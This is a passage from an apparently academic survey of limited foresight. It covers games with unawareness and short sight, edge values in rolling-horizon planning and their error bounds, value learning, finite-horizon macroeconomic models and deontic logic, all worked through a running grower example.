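A single tree cannot represent players who disagree about which game they are playing, so Halpern and Rêgo use a collection of trees. One is the modeller's game, which contains every real possibility and records what each player is aware of at each position. Each of the others is a game that some player might take to be the real one. For each position in any of the trees, a mapping gives the tree that the player moving there believes is the real game. Suppose A knows all the moves but thinks there is a probability p that B is unaware of the option to go down. In A's tree, chance first decides whether B is aware of it. If an aware B would go down, going across is worth 2(1 − p) to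 A, so A goes across when p is below 1/2.

An equilibrium in this framework contains a separate strategy for each tree a player might believe in, and each strategy must be a best reply within its tree. Halpern and Rêgo treat a player before and after a discovery as two different agents, because nobody can plan for a discovery they cannot imagine. They prove that every game with awareness has such an equilibrium. The equilibrium need not match what the players expect, so *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) distinguishes the positions a player expects to reach from those that occur. The two coincide when there is only one tree.

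Grossi and Turrini translated short sight into this framework by having each player believe that the game is exactly the part they see. At the start, the two-year grower believes that the game tree ends after two years, with endpoints worth 6, 3, −1 and 2. The translation turns every finite game with short sight into a game with awareness that belongs to the most general class Halpern and Rêgo allow. In this class, a player may believe in a game quite different from the real one.

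Their correspondence theorem shows the converse, that every game with awareness they call coherent is the translation of some game with short sight. In a coherent game, every believed game is the real game from the current position onwards with some continuations cut off, so nobody imagines moves that do not exist. A single ranking of all positions must also agree with each player's preferences in every believed game. The coherent games are therefore exactly the games with awareness that represent short sight.

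The theorem is about the structure of games, not how players think or behave. Grossi and Turrini remarked that Halpern and Rêgo's 2006 version had no equilibrium analysis for the most general class. The 2007 version extends the existence proof to that class, so a general result on equilibria already covered short-sighted players. Sight-compatible equilibrium is stricter because it requires each move to come from backward induction within the player's view.

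The translation also changes what the player believes. A chess player who looks three moves ahead knows that the game continues, but the translated player believes that it ends there. Halpern and Rêgo's model of awareness of unawareness is closer to the chess player's case. A player can include a "virtual move" in its game tree, which stands for something that it knows might happen but cannot describe, and attach an estimated payoff to it. A country that suspects its enemy of having an unknown weapon might seek peace because of such an estimate. Halpern and Rêgo compare these estimates to the evaluations that chess programs make of the board after searching to a certain depth.

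### The ranking of unfinished positions

Grossi and Turrini's players start with fixed priority sequences and know one another's. The model does not explain where these priorities come from or whether they are good. Turrini later criticized the earlier games for this and calculated edge values from sampled continuations instead. *Preference Dynamics in Games with Short Sight* (2014) also relaxes the assumption, by letting players leave some criteria unranked against each other and letting their preferences change when their priorities, beliefs or sight change.

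Liu's objective ranking raises the same problem. The objective value of a one-year-old orchard could be the money it has earned so far, which is 0, or the total it will earn if the grower tends it, which is 11. With the first value, the grower needs a horizon of three years to choose correctly at the start. With the second, a horizon of one year is enough, because the grain position is worth 9 and the orchard position 11.

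## Where do the values at the edge of foresight come from?

Grossi and Turrini give their players priority sequences, which only rank the positions at the edge of sight. A grower who also counts the payments received on the way there needs a number for each edge position, in the same units as the payments.

### Lookahead with an edge value

Suppose an agent looks N steps ahead and multiplies a payment by a discount factor d for each step it has to wait. Write r(t) for the payment in step t, m for the position the plan reaches after N steps, and v(m) for the edge value of that position. The agent chooses the plan that maximizes

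r(1) + d·r(2) + … + dᴺ⁻¹·r(N) + dᴺ·v(m).

When outcomes depend on chance, the agent maximizes the average of this sum. The short-sighted growers in the earlier examples used the same formula with d = 1 and v(m) = 0.

As in Grossi and Turrini's games, the agent takes only the first step of its plan and then plans again. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) traces this rolling horizon to control theory and operations research in the 1960s and 1970s. Chemical engineers who used it to control industrial processes called it model predictive control. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, works in much the same way. It runs a long search, then uses a neural network to evaluate the positions where the search stops.

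Looking further ahead is one way to improve the edge values. In *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) write the N-step choice as a one-step choice with better values. For example, the grower with a two-year horizon chooses exactly like a one-year grower who values a grain field at 3 and a young orchard at 2, the most that each can earn in the second year. An agent with exact edge values never needs to look more than one step ahead.

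### How accurate the edge values must be

After the first year, the correct values are 6 for the grain field and 11 for the orchard. The table shows what a grower with a one-year horizon does with these and other values.

| Value of grain field | Value of young orchard | Total for grain | Total for orchard | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11 | 9 | 11 | Orchard |
| 6.9 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 10.1 | Orchard |
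| 6 | 8 | 9 | 8 | Grain |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 | Orchard |

The correct totals differ by 2. If each edge value is wrong by less than 1, grain totals less than 10 and the orchard more than 10, so the choice stays the same. Valuing the orchard at 8 reverses the choice and leaves the grower with 2 less. In the last row the orchard is again valued at 8, but the grower undervalues the grain field by the same amount and still chooses correctly, because the edge values affect the choice only through the difference between them.

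The grower makes this choice once. An agent who keeps planning afresh can make a similar mistake at every step, and there is a limit to what this can cost. Let e be the largest error in any edge value. According to a lemma in *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025), an agent that looks one step ahead loses at most 2de/(1 − d) compared with the best possible course of action. Each further step of lookahead multiplies the largest error by d or less, as Efroni and colleagues explain, so N − 1 further steps reduce it to at most dᴺ⁻¹e. Putting this in place of e gives

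loss ≤ 2dᴺe / (1 − d).

The factor 2 covers the case in which the agent overvalues the option it takes by e and undervalues a better one by e. The factor dᴺ is there because the edge is N steps away, and dividing by 1 − d adds up the mistakes from all later steps. With d = 0.9 and e = 1, the limits are as follows.

| Steps of lookahead | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18.00 |
| 10 | 6.97 |
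| 20 | 2.43 |

For comparison, a payment of 1 at every step forever is worth 10. Halving the error in the edge values lowers the limit about as much as looking seven steps further. If the agent has two options at each step, those seven steps multiply the number of histories by 128, so improving the edge values may well take less computation.

An agent can lose this much by procrastinating. Suppose it could switch at any time to a routine that pays 0.70 more per step. It plans ten steps ahead, and its estimate is 1 too low for the position it would reach by switching now and 1 too high for the position it would reach by switching one step later. Discounted over ten steps, this difference of 2 is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, which offsets the loss from waiting one step. The agent therefore waits, plans again, makes the same two errors and waits again. It loses 0.70 at every step, for a discounted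 total of 6.97. If it completed each ten-step plan before making another, it would lose no more than about 1.07. Replanning lets an agent use new information, but it also lets the agent postpone the good part of its plan indefinitely.

Singh and Yee derived a slightly tighter limit. They credit Bertsekas with the first guarantee, in 1987, that small errors in the values cannot make performance arbitrarily bad. These limits require d to be below 1, so they do not cover the grower, who does not discount. But a related test works for a single choice with or without discounting. If the best option beats the next best by more than 2dᴺe, the agent chooses it. For the grower, 2e must be less than 2, which is the condition found above. An agent can apply the test only if it knows how wrong its edge values are, and it would need the true values to be sure of that.

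### Rules of thumb

The simplest source of edge values is a fixed formula. In 1950 Shannon proposed one for chess that gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. The king counts 200, so that losing it outweighs everything else. The formula subtracts half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The value of a position is one side's score minus the other's.

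In Grossi and Turrini's chess example, Black leads by 7 points on material just before White gives mate. Shannon knew of this kind of error and wanted the program to apply the formula only in quiet positions, not, for instance, halfway through an exchange of queens, when one side is a queen ahead for a single move. The program would therefore have to search further along lines with captures or threats, and stop sooner elsewhere.

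A formula like this takes little computation to apply and needs no experience of the game. But its weights have to come from someone who already knows which features of a position matter, and the formula repeats its errors in every game.

### Averages over sampled continuations

In the games that Turrini proposed later, the player follows some continuations from each edge position to the end of the game and takes the average:

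v(m) = the average payoff of the sampled endings that can follow m.

The player explores these continuations at random, without assuming that anyone moves sensibly. This is a basic form of Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero and similar programs use a more selective version.

For the grower, random continuations give a misleading answer. A young orchard leads to 11 if the grower tends it and 2 if the grower clears it, an average of 6.5. A grain field leads to 6 or 5, an average of 5.5. With a one-year horizon, planting grain is therefore valued at 3 + 5.5 = 8.5 and planting the orchard at 6.5, so the grower plants grain. The average undervalues the orchard by 4.5 because it gives equal weight to clearing the trees, which the grower would never do.

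More sampling leads to worse choices here. A grower who samples one continuation from each position has an even chance of drawing the tended orchard, and plants the orchard if so, while a grower who samples every continuation always plants grain. Looking one year further helps, because only one continuation then follows each edge position, so the averages are exact.

A grower could also set the edge values by sampling continuations in which someone follows a reasonable rule, a method engineers call rollout. Under the rule "keep whatever is planted", this correctly values the grain field at 6 and the orchard at 11. The rule need not be this good. If the edge values are the exact values of following some rule, choosing by lookahead does at least as well as following that rule throughout. Rollout was a main reason for the strength of the 1996 version of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that looked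 a short way ahead and then simulated further play. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that rollout requires a simulator that can start from any position. People seldom have such a simulator for their own lives.

### Learning from experience

Suppose the grower farms one such field after another and keeps an estimate of what each position is worth. When the grower moves from position m to position m′ and receives a payment r, the temporal-difference rule revises the estimate for m:

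new v(m) = v(m) + a·[r + d·v(m′) − v(m)].

The term in brackets is the difference between what the grower now expects and what the grower expected a moment ago. The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, determines how much of that difference is added to the old estimate.

Suppose the grower inherits a young orchard, values it at 5, and tends it for a year. The year's return is −1, and it leaves a tended orchard, which the grower correctly values at 12. With a = 0.5 and no discounting, the difference is −1 + 12 − 5 = 6, and the estimate rises from 5 to 8. That is still too low for the grower to plant an orchard on the next field, because the grower expects 9 from grain. Tending one more young orchard would raise the estimate to 9.5, which is high enough. But a grower who always takes the option that looks best will not plant one, so the estimate stays at 8.

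*Learning to Play Games in Extensive Form by Valuation* (Jehiel and Samet, 2000) studies when learners escape this trap. The player assigns a number to each of its own moves and plays the available move with the highest number, breaking ties at random. In the simplest version, after each game the player replaces the number of every move it made with that game's payoff. It plans no further than its next move and remembers only these numbers from earlier games.

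This is enough in games that the player can only win or lose. If the player has a way to force a win and none of its initial values is negative, then with probability 1 it wins every game from some point on, whatever the other players do. In one example, moving right always wins, and moving left wins only if the opponent then makes a mistake. Both moves start with the value 0. Once the player tries right, that move has the value 1 and left has 0, so the player keeps choosing right. If it tries left and wins, it keeps choosing left until the opponent stops making the mistake. The value of left then returns to 0, and the player is again equally likely to choose either move. The player can fail to discover the move that forces a win only if it keeps winning without it.

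The method can fail when there are more than two payoffs. In another example, a single player can move right, which yields 2, or left, which leads to a second choice between 10 and −10. If the player first goes left and then chooses −10, it assigns left the value −10. After trying right once, it goes right forever and gets 2 each time.

Occasional experiments alone do not solve the problem. Suppose the player knows which second move is better, but makes a random move with some small probability. Whenever an experiment ends in −10, the player avoids going left until another experiment happens to end in 10. In the long run, it collects 2 half the time. To solve the problem, the player must also value each move at the average of all the payoffs that have followed it.

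With both changes, Jehiel and Samet proved two results, which hold with probability 1 if the player experiments rarely enough:

- A single learner's average payoff comes as close as desired to the most it can guarantee itself, or exceeds it, whatever the others do.
- If everyone learns this way and backward induction has a unique solution, there is a time after which everyone plays that solution, apart from the experiments.

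The grower is a one-player case of the second result. Let q be the probability of making a random choice instead of the one that looks best. Half of these random choices are wrong, so the average payoff from planting an orchard approaches 11 − 4.5q and the average from planting grain approaches 9 − 0.5q. The orchard has the higher average as long as q is below 1/2. Such a learner doesn't need to know anything about the other players, including their moves and how many of them there are.

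Learning takes many repetitions, however. Almost every chess position after the first few moves has occurred only once in recorded play, so a player cannot learn a separate value for each. Jehiel and Samet suggest grouping similar moves and revising their values together. The learner then gets enough experience of each group, but ignores the differences between the moves within it.

Another difficulty arises when a learner uses its edge values to plan several steps ahead and then uses the same values to judge how well the plan turned out. Efroni and colleagues showed that this can make the values worse. With d = 0.9, two steps of planning and one step of evaluation, the largest error can grow by 71 per cent in a single revision. If the learner instead judges the plan using the improved values that the planning produced, the error shrinks by at least 19 per cent, provided that the initial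 values meet a consistency condition and the calculations are exact.

### A household that plans a few quarters ahead

Woodford (2018), in *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite*, used the design of chess and Go programs to model households and firms. Standard macroeconomic models assume rational expectations, meaning that people plan over an unlimited future and forecast it as well as the model itself would. Woodford's household plans its spending for the current period and the next k periods. It maximizes the average of

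u(C₀) + d·u(C₁) + … + dᵏ·u(Cₖ) + dᵏ⁺¹·v(B),

where C₀ is spending now, u(C) is the satisfaction from spending C in one period, and B is the wealth left at the end of the plan. From one period to the next, wealth changes according to

next wealth = (1 + interest rate) × (wealth, adjusted for inflation, + income − spending).

The household spends C₀ and then plans afresh. Within its horizon, it understands how the economy works and takes account of everything the central bank has announced. Its income depends on the spending of other people, who are planning too. To keep its reasoning within its horizon, the household assumes that j periods from now everyone, itself included, will plan only k − j periods ahead. This assumption is false, because everyone will again plan k periods ahead then.

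The edge value v(B) comes from past experience. Woodford argues that people can plan in detail from the situation they are in, but can only learn average values for broad classes of situations. In the basic model the household learns what a given amount of wealth has usually been worth, whatever else is going on. If inflation and interest rates have been steady for a long time, the correct value is

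v(B) = u(Y + (1 − d)·B/Π) / (1 − d),

where Y is normal income and Π is the price level divided by that of the period before. A household in this steady world can spend its income and the real interest on its wealth for ever. With d = 0.99, no inflation, an income of 50 and wealth of 100, it can spend 51 every quarter.

These values become wrong when conditions stop being steady. If the real interest rate falls to zero permanently, wealth of 100 no longer adds anything to what the household can spend each quarter indefinitely, but under the old formula it still adds 1 a quarter. An announcement that rates will stay low does not correct the formula, because the household has never lived under such a policy and so cannot have learned its effects from experience.

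This matters only if the change outlasts the household's planning horizon. If the central bank promises low interest rates for a period that ends within that horizon, the old values are correct again by the time the household's plan stops, and the model gives the same result as one of the rational-expectations solutions. The two approaches give different results for longer promises. Under rational expectations, a promise to hold rates down raises output and inflation today, and the effect grows without limit as the promise gets longer. Economists call this the forward guidance puzzle, because few believe that a policy change decades away could matter so much now. In Woodford's model, extending the promise beyond the household's horizon has no further effect.

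If rates stay low permanently, the household behaves rather like the procrastinating agent. Saving earns little, so the household plans to spend more now and less later. The next quarter it makes a new plan with the same old values and again chooses to spend more now and less later, so the planned cut in spending never happens.

Woodford did not think it plausible that people would go on like this for ever, so the full model lets them learn. When the household makes its plan, it also calculates how well it could do from today's situation with any other amount of wealth. Call this estimate w(B). The household then moves part of the way towards it:

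new v(B) = v(B) + g·[w(B) − v(B)],

with g between 0 and 1. This has the same form as the temporal-difference rule, except that the household learns from a plan several periods long and can revise the value of wealth it has never held. In a constant environment its values converge to the correct ones.

But household spending helps determine economic conditions, so those conditions may change while households learn. Suppose the central bank holds its interest rate permanently below the old level. Under rational expectations, inflation must eventually be lower too, because in the long run the interest rate equals a fixed real rate plus inflation. Some economists have concluded from this that central banks could raise inflation by raising interest rates. In Woodford's model, low rates increase spending and inflation, people revise their values, which increases both again, and inflation spirals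 upwards until the bank abandons the policy. The economy never reaches the long-run state in which low rates go with low inflation.

### Values learned before a crisis

Woodford and Xie (2019), in *Policy Options at the Zero Lower Bound When Foresight is Limited*, applied the model to a financial crisis. A sudden demand for safe assets means that the central bank would need an interest rate below zero to keep inflation on target, but it cannot cut the rate that far. The crisis has some chance of ending each quarter. Households and firms learned the values they use at the edge of their foresight during the calm years before the crisis.

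Limited foresight makes the slump milder because people do not consider the bad quarters that may lie beyond their horizon. Even with a ten-year horizon, output falls only a little more than half as far as it does under rational expectations.

Limited foresight also weakens the remedies. Under rational expectations, each extra dollar of government purchases raises output by $2.30, until purchases have risen by about 8 per cent of GDP and the slump is over. Much of this effect arises because people expect higher output and inflation later in the crisis. With a horizon of ten quarters, the effect of an extra dollar falls below one dollar before purchases have risen by 1 per cent of GDP. At that point, people expect output to recover within their horizon and the central bank to respond by raising interest rates.

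In the standard model, handing out borrowed money has no effect on demand because households save it to pay the future taxes. Short-sighted households ignore taxes beyond their horizon and spend some of the money, but a transfer worth a full quarter's GDP still raises output by at most 0.3 per cent. The government can achieve more if the central bank also promises to keep interest rates at their lower limit throughout the crisis, even if inflation goes above its target. The promise works because people wrongly calculate that inflation might go above the target, which it never does in the simulations.

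The clearest evidence on edge values comes from comparing two cases in which a central bank promises to make up for any shortfall in prices during a crisis by keeping interest rates low afterwards, until prices return to their old path. In the first case, the bank announces this policy only when the crisis begins. In the second, it has always followed the policy, so people have learned to expect a period of low interest rates after prices fall behind, and their edge values reflect this.

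The two policies are identical from the start of the crisis, and under rational expectations they have identical effects. In the limited-foresight model, prices and output fall less under the long-standing rule. The difference is considerable if people plan only a few quarters ahead and almost disappears if they plan five years ahead or more. This fits the error limit, since the values at the edge of foresight matter less when the edge is further away. Woodford and Xie conclude that short horizons strengthen the case for following simple rules in normal times, although one might expect improvising to be better when people cannot work out a rule's consequences.

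### Conditions that stay as they are

An agent with no relevant experience can still assume that the world beyond its horizon will stay the way it looks at the horizon. Suppose the orchard will yield 12 crates of fruit in the third year, and the price of a crate will fall from 1 today to 0.5 by then. A grower who can forecast prices for only two years knows how trees grow and counts the third-year harvest, but values it at today's price. The young orchard seems to be worth 11, so the grower plants it. It is actually worth 5, and grain would have brought 9. If the price had held, the assumption would have given exactly the right value.

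Islah and Light (2025), in *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents*, built this assumption into a model of a whole economy. They were responding to a problem that Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, illustrates with a mortgage. Future interest rates depend on how much everyone in the economy will own, so under rational expectations a house buyer must forecast the entire distribution of wealth to forecast rates. Economists struggle to do this with their best computers, and Moll finds it implausible that house buyers do it.

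In a bounded foresight equilibrium, each agent forecasts economic conditions for N periods, with a separate forecast for each course that booms and recessions might take. After that, the agent treats conditions as constant. They might stay at the last forecast level, for example, or at an average of earlier levels. The agent still plans its own saving over an unlimited future, so the edge value is what it could achieve under those constant conditions. The equilibrium has three requirements:

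1. Each agent's decisions are the best ones given its forecasts.
2. The distribution of wealth over the next N periods follows from those decisions.
3. The forecasts for those N periods match that distribution.

Agents can therefore be wrong about what lies beyond the horizon, but their forecasts up to it fit everyone's current plans. Those forecasts can still turn out wrong because the plans change when the horizon moves on. Islah and Light proved that such an equilibrium exists if payoffs and agents' best decisions vary continuously with conditions and some technical assumptions hold. It can reduce to the standard equilibrium in which nothing changes when N = 0 and there are no economy-wide shocks, and it becomes the rational-expectations equilibrium when N is unlimited.

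Agents calculate these edge values from their forecasts, so the values respond at once to any news about the next N periods, whereas the values learned by Woodford's households respond only as experience accumulates. But the assumption is bound to fail in an economy that keeps moving between boom and recession. An agent with N = 0 may know that a recession could begin next year and still plan as if today's interest rate would last forever, because it cannot tell what a recession would do to the rate.

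Islah and Light simulated a standard model of saving in which the economy alternates between good and bad times, and measured how much the total capital stock varied.

| Periods of foresight | Standard deviation of capital |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.265 |
| 1 | 0.324 |
| 2 | 0.377 |
| Full horizon (approximation) | 0.483 |

Agents who expect constant interest rates underestimate how much the rates will change, so they adjust their saving less, and the economy varies less. With more foresight, they react to the changes they see coming, which makes those changes larger. As a result, forecast errors grow at first as the horizon lengthens, but they must eventually shrink as the agents approach full foresight.

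## How do obligations change when values are cut off or revised?

A longer horizon or a better edge value can change which option looks best to the grower, but in Horty's theory it cannot change what the grower ought to do, because each history keeps the same value throughout. Fixed values cause problems when the scale is coarse. Van Berkel and Lyon showed that fixed values of 0 and 1 can leave people with no duties in situations where they should still have some, such as a duty to make amends.

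### Duties that vanish under fixed values

Logicians often give acceptable histories the value 1 and all others 0. Two values are enough for obligations at a single moment, since Murakami proved that the laws stay the same with more values, but they can be too few when the agent has to choose again later. The table replaces the grower's payments with three invented sets of values and shows which obligations follow from each.

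| | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain, then repeat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Grain, then fallow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Orchard, then tend | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Orchard, then clear | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Duty at the start | Plant orchard | Plant orchard | Plant orchard |
| Duty after planting grain | None | Repeat | Repeat |
| Duty after planting the orchard | Tend | None | Tend |

With set A, the grower ought to plant the orchard. A grower who plants grain instead has only two histories left, both worth 0, and so has no duty to repeat the crop, even though leaving the field fallow would earn less. With set B, a grower who plants grain does have this contrary-to-duty obligation to repeat the crop, but a grower who plants the orchard has no duty to tend it.

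No assignment of 0s and 1s to the histories yields all three duties. With only two values, all of one option's histories rank at or below another's only if the lower option has no 1s or the upper option has no 0s. So the orchard can beat grain only if both grain histories are worth 0 or both orchard histories are worth 1. In either case, at one of the two moments next spring, the histories still possible all have the same value, and the agent has nothing to choose between. Duties cannot return after that, because the set of possible histories only shrinks. The agent then "ought" to secure only what is already settled, and cannot fail to do so.

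Van Berkel and Lyon worked through the case of two agents who each have two options and a duty to take one of them. Values of 0 and 1 allow only three patterns.

| If both comply | If one complies | If neither complies | When later duties are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | All 1 | Some 0 | Only if neither complies |
| Some 1 | All 0 | All 0 | Only if both comply |
| All 1 | Both 0 and 1 | All 0 | Only if exactly one complies |

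Van Berkel and Lyon found three patterns of obligation unacceptable because each rules out recovery in cases where it should clearly be possible. Suppose John and Paul have quarrelled, and each ought to try to work things out. In the first pattern, if John tries and Paul does not, Paul cannot owe John an apology afterwards. In the second, Paul's failure to try also frees John from every later duty. In the third, neither can have a duty to seek help if both fail to try, or to thank the other if both try.

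The example of John and Paul comes from van Berkel's doctoral thesis, *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (2023), which states the problem as a theorem. In the thesis's version, each ought to try to work things out. If both try, each ought later to thank the other, and if either fails to try, each ought to get help from friends. The story is consistent in TDS, van Berkel and Lyon's temporal logic, but it cannot be true in any model that gives each history a fixed value of 0 or 1. These models therefore obey the law that nobody is ever in this situation, which TDS cannot prove, so the number of values matters once the logic can refer to the future.

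### Richer scales

Set C solves the grower's problem by using a third value. Van Berkel uses four values for John and Paul. A history is worth 4 or 3 if both try to work things out, and 2 or 1 otherwise. In each case, it gets the lower value if neither of them does what duty then requires.

These numbers produce the right duties later on, but not the duty to try. If Paul does not try, the possible histories are worth 2 or 1 whether or not John tries. Trying does not dominate, because not trying could lead to a 2 while trying could lead to a 1. The example works if the scale is extended by one step, so that histories are worth 4 or 3 if both try, 3 or 2 if only one does, and 2 or 1 if neither does.

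The repair shows how demanding the condition for a duty is. Given what the others do, the worst history after meeting the duty must be at least as good as the best history after breaking it. The grower's actual payments don't meet this condition, so the grower has no duty to plant the orchard, no matter how fine the scale is.

Natural numbers also cannot represent the values of histories if the agent always has a duty that it could break. After a breach, the remaining histories have values between zero and some upper limit. Each further duty splits this range into two parts that share at most one number, so along some path a finite number of splits leaves a single value, and the duties end. TDS allows endless duties of this kind, so the argument counts against van Berkel's conjecture that the laws of TDS are exactly those of histories valued in natural numbers.

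Using real numbers as values avoids the difficulty, as van Berkel and Lyon had noted without giving an example. One way is to add 1/2 to a history's value for compliance at the first moment, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on. An agent who meets only today's duty then gets 1/2, while one who breaks it and meets all later duties gets 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds 1/2. Breaking today's duty therefore never gives a higher value than meeting it, whatever the agent does later.

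But each duty must now weigh as much as all later duties combined. Suppose instead that every act of compliance is worth 1, discounted by a factor d for each step of delay. Complying only today is worth 1, and complying at every later moment but not today is worth d/(1 − d), which is more than 1 whenever d is above 1/2. In that case, the agent has no duty to comply today, because its later conduct could matter more.

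### Values that start afresh at each moment

Van Berkel and Lyon's other remedy attaches values to worlds instead of whole histories, so that the modeller can assign new 0s and 1s at every moment. At the start, the orchard histories get 1 and the grain histories get 0. Next spring, if the grower planted grain, repeating gets 1 and fallow gets 0. These two values are enough for all three of the grower's duties to hold.

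The drawback of fresh values is that they can't be compared across moments. Horty wanted fixed values partly because they show that making amends is second best. When values are fixed to histories, John and Paul can still do their duty after failing to work things out, but they end up lower on the scale than if they had tried. With fresh values, thanking each other and getting help from friends can both be worth 1, so the later values don't show that one of these situations is worse than the other.

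Revising values also requires a rule for choosing the new ones. In 2019 van Berkel and Lyon suggested "a dynamic approach" for agents with limited foresight, but only in part of a sentence and without definitions.

Their later work went in other directions. Where the thesis extends the 2019 paper, it lists open questions such as whether TDS is decidable and how conditional obligations would behave in it. Its final chapter proposes research on agents' abilities and on explaining obligations. In 2024, Lyon and van Berkel considered only choices at a single moment. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, which predates the suggestion, presents a model in which agents are excused if they lack the knowledge to do what they ought, but each history still has a fixed number.

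The closest later logic is in Rong and Ding's *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025). Time advances in steps, and the language has operators for "next" and "until", so it can express a borrower's duty to pay interest every year until the loan is repaid. Rong and Ding proved that an algorithm can decide whether any given formula is valid. But their models label some actions as allowed without deriving the labels from values, and they acknowledge that they don't explain why some norms persist and others lapse. A brief search found no published logic that develops the 2019 suggestion.

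### The grower's duties within a horizon

A simple way to develop it is to keep Horty's dominance test but count only the payments within the agent's horizon. The grower example below illustrates this.

| What the grower counts at the start | Grain | Orchard | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | {3} | {0} | Plant grain |
| Two years | {6, 3} | {−1, 2} | Plant grain |
| Three years | {9, 8} | {11, 2} | None |
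| Three years, assuming the best choice next spring | {9} | {11} | Plant orchard |

With a two-year horizon, the worst grain history has a value of 3 and the best orchard history has a value of 2, so the grower has a duty to plant grain regardless of what they do next spring. That duty disappears when the horizon is extended to a third year. A duty to plant the orchard replaces it only if the grower can also count on tending the trees.

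The grower's duties next spring also depend on the horizon. In a grain field, the grower ought to repeat the crop whether the horizon is one year or two. In a young orchard, the grower ought to clear the trees if the horizon is one year, since clearing is worth 2 and tending −1, but ought to tend them if it is two years, since tending is then worth 11 and clearing 2.

An agent who breaches a duty and then meets the resulting contrary-to-duty obligation can then end up better off than one who complied throughout. Suppose a grower with a two-year horizon plants the orchard in breach of the duty to plant grain. The next spring this grower ought to tend the trees, and by doing so ends with 11, whereas a grower who complied throughout would have ended with 9. With fixed values, a lone agent's breach could never lead to a better history than complying by taking the dominating option. A grower with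 a one-year horizon who commits the same breach and then does its duty clears the orchard and ends with only 2.

The duties can also change while the horizon stays the same. In the earlier learning example, the grower values a young orchard at 8 and expects 9 from grain, and so ought to plant grain. Once experience raises the orchard's value to 9.5, the grower ought to plant the orchard. Moral philosophers dispute whether such duties really bind the grower or only seem to from the grower's point of view.

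### New facts, new information and new standards

A duty may change because the world changed, because the agent learned more about it, or because the standard of value changed. In *Deontic Logic and Preference Change*, van Benthem and Liu (2014) distinguish these causes and develop logics for changes in information and in evaluation.

Rong and Ding give an example in which obligations change because people's actions change the facts, without anyone needing to learn anything or change their mind about what matters. When someone offers to sell a phone at a certain price, the buyer has no duty to pay before accepting the offer. After accepting it, the buyer ought to hand over the money and the seller ought to hand over the phone. In Rong and Ding's logic, people's actions at one moment can't change their duties at that moment, but can change their duties at the next.

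To model changes in information, van Benthem and Liu start with a ranking of possible worlds, which in the grower's case are the four histories. Whatever is true in all the best worlds ought to be the case, as in the simple theory that Horty rejected. They also allow for conditions, so that A ought to be the case given B if A is true in all the best of the worlds where B is true. When an agent learns for certain that B is true, the worlds where B is false drop out and the rest keep their order. For plain facts, whatever ought to be the case given B then ought to be the case unconditionally.

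This gives a way to tell whether the ranking itself has changed. A grower who ranks the histories by their three-year totals accepts at the start that, given grain, they ought to repeat the crop, and after planting grain they have a plain duty to do so. The two-year grower accepts at the start that, given an orchard, they ought to clear the trees, because clearing is worth 2 and tending −1. But after planting an orchard, this grower ought to tend it. Ruling out the grain histories cannot explain this reversal, so the two orchard histories must have changed places in the ranking.

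Information can also change a duty without ruling out any possibility. Van Benthem and Liu describe a proposal by Craig Boutilier that ranks worlds twice, by how normal they are and by how good they are. An agent's goal is then whatever holds in the best of the most normal worlds. If the grower regards a frost-free spring as normal, the best normal history is the tended orchard, worth 11. If a forecast makes frost the normal expectation, the tended orchard brings −1 in every normal world, and the best normal history is repeated grain, worth 9. The grower still thinks a frost-free spring is possible and still ranks a fruitful orchard above grain.

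It is not always clear which kind of change has taken place. Van Benthem and Liu point out that logicians can sometimes model the same story, such as someone buying a house, either as a change in information or as a change in preference. The third year coming into the grower's view is another such case:

- As a change in information, the grower always cares about the three-year total but does not know what the third year will bring. At the start, the grower has to allow for several possible harvests, and time rules out all but one.
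- As a change in preference, the grower cares only about money received within two years of the present. As the present moves on, so does the standard.

The informational version requires the grower to have thought of the third year from the start, at least as a list of possibilities. A grower who can see only two years ahead has no such list. The preference version does not require this, but it implies that the grower's standard was different at the start, so planting grain was the right choice by that standard. Liu's preference-sight trees lie between the two, because the objective ranking stays fixed and only the agent's own preferences change.

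Van Benthem and Liu see a related gap in deontic logic as a whole, which usually treats agents as if they saw every consequence of what they know and have promised. They write, "I owe you careful deliberation, not omniscience", and call for models that represent the steps of an agent's reasoning.

### How commands change a ranking

To model a change of standard, van Benthem and Liu keep the worlds and change their order. They describe several ways of doing so, which differ in how much of the old order survives. Suppose an authority wants the grower to plant grain:

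- A suggestion cancels every judgment that an orchard history is at least as good as a grain history. It puts nothing in their place.
- A conservative command moves the best grain history to the top and leaves the others in their old order.
- A radical command places every grain history above every orchard history. Within each group, the old order remains.

The table applies these changes to the grower's ranking by three-year totals. It compares duties based on the best histories, as in van Benthem and Liu's logic, with duties based on Horty's dominance test.

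| Change | New order, best first | Duty from the best histories | Duty from dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tend, repeat, fallow, clear | Plant orchard | None |
| Suggestion | Repeat and tend both unbeaten | None | None |
| Conservative command | Repeat, tend, fallow, clear | Plant grain | None |
| Radical command | Repeat, fallow, tend, clear | Plant grain | Plant grain |

The suggestion removes the duty to plant the orchard without creating a duty to plant grain. The grower no longer ranks the tended orchard above repeated grain, but does not rank it below repeated grain either. The two commands differ in what they require if the grower is not going to repeat the grain crop. The next best choice is a fallow field under the radical command and a tended orchard under the conservative command.

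Only the radical command creates a duty under the dominance test. The conservative command ranks repeated grain planting first, but a grower who plants grain might still leave the field fallow next spring, and that outcome now ranks below a tended orchard. Van Benthem and Liu's basic rule has no choice cells and does not account for this possibility, just as it would not account for the chance of losing a gamble.

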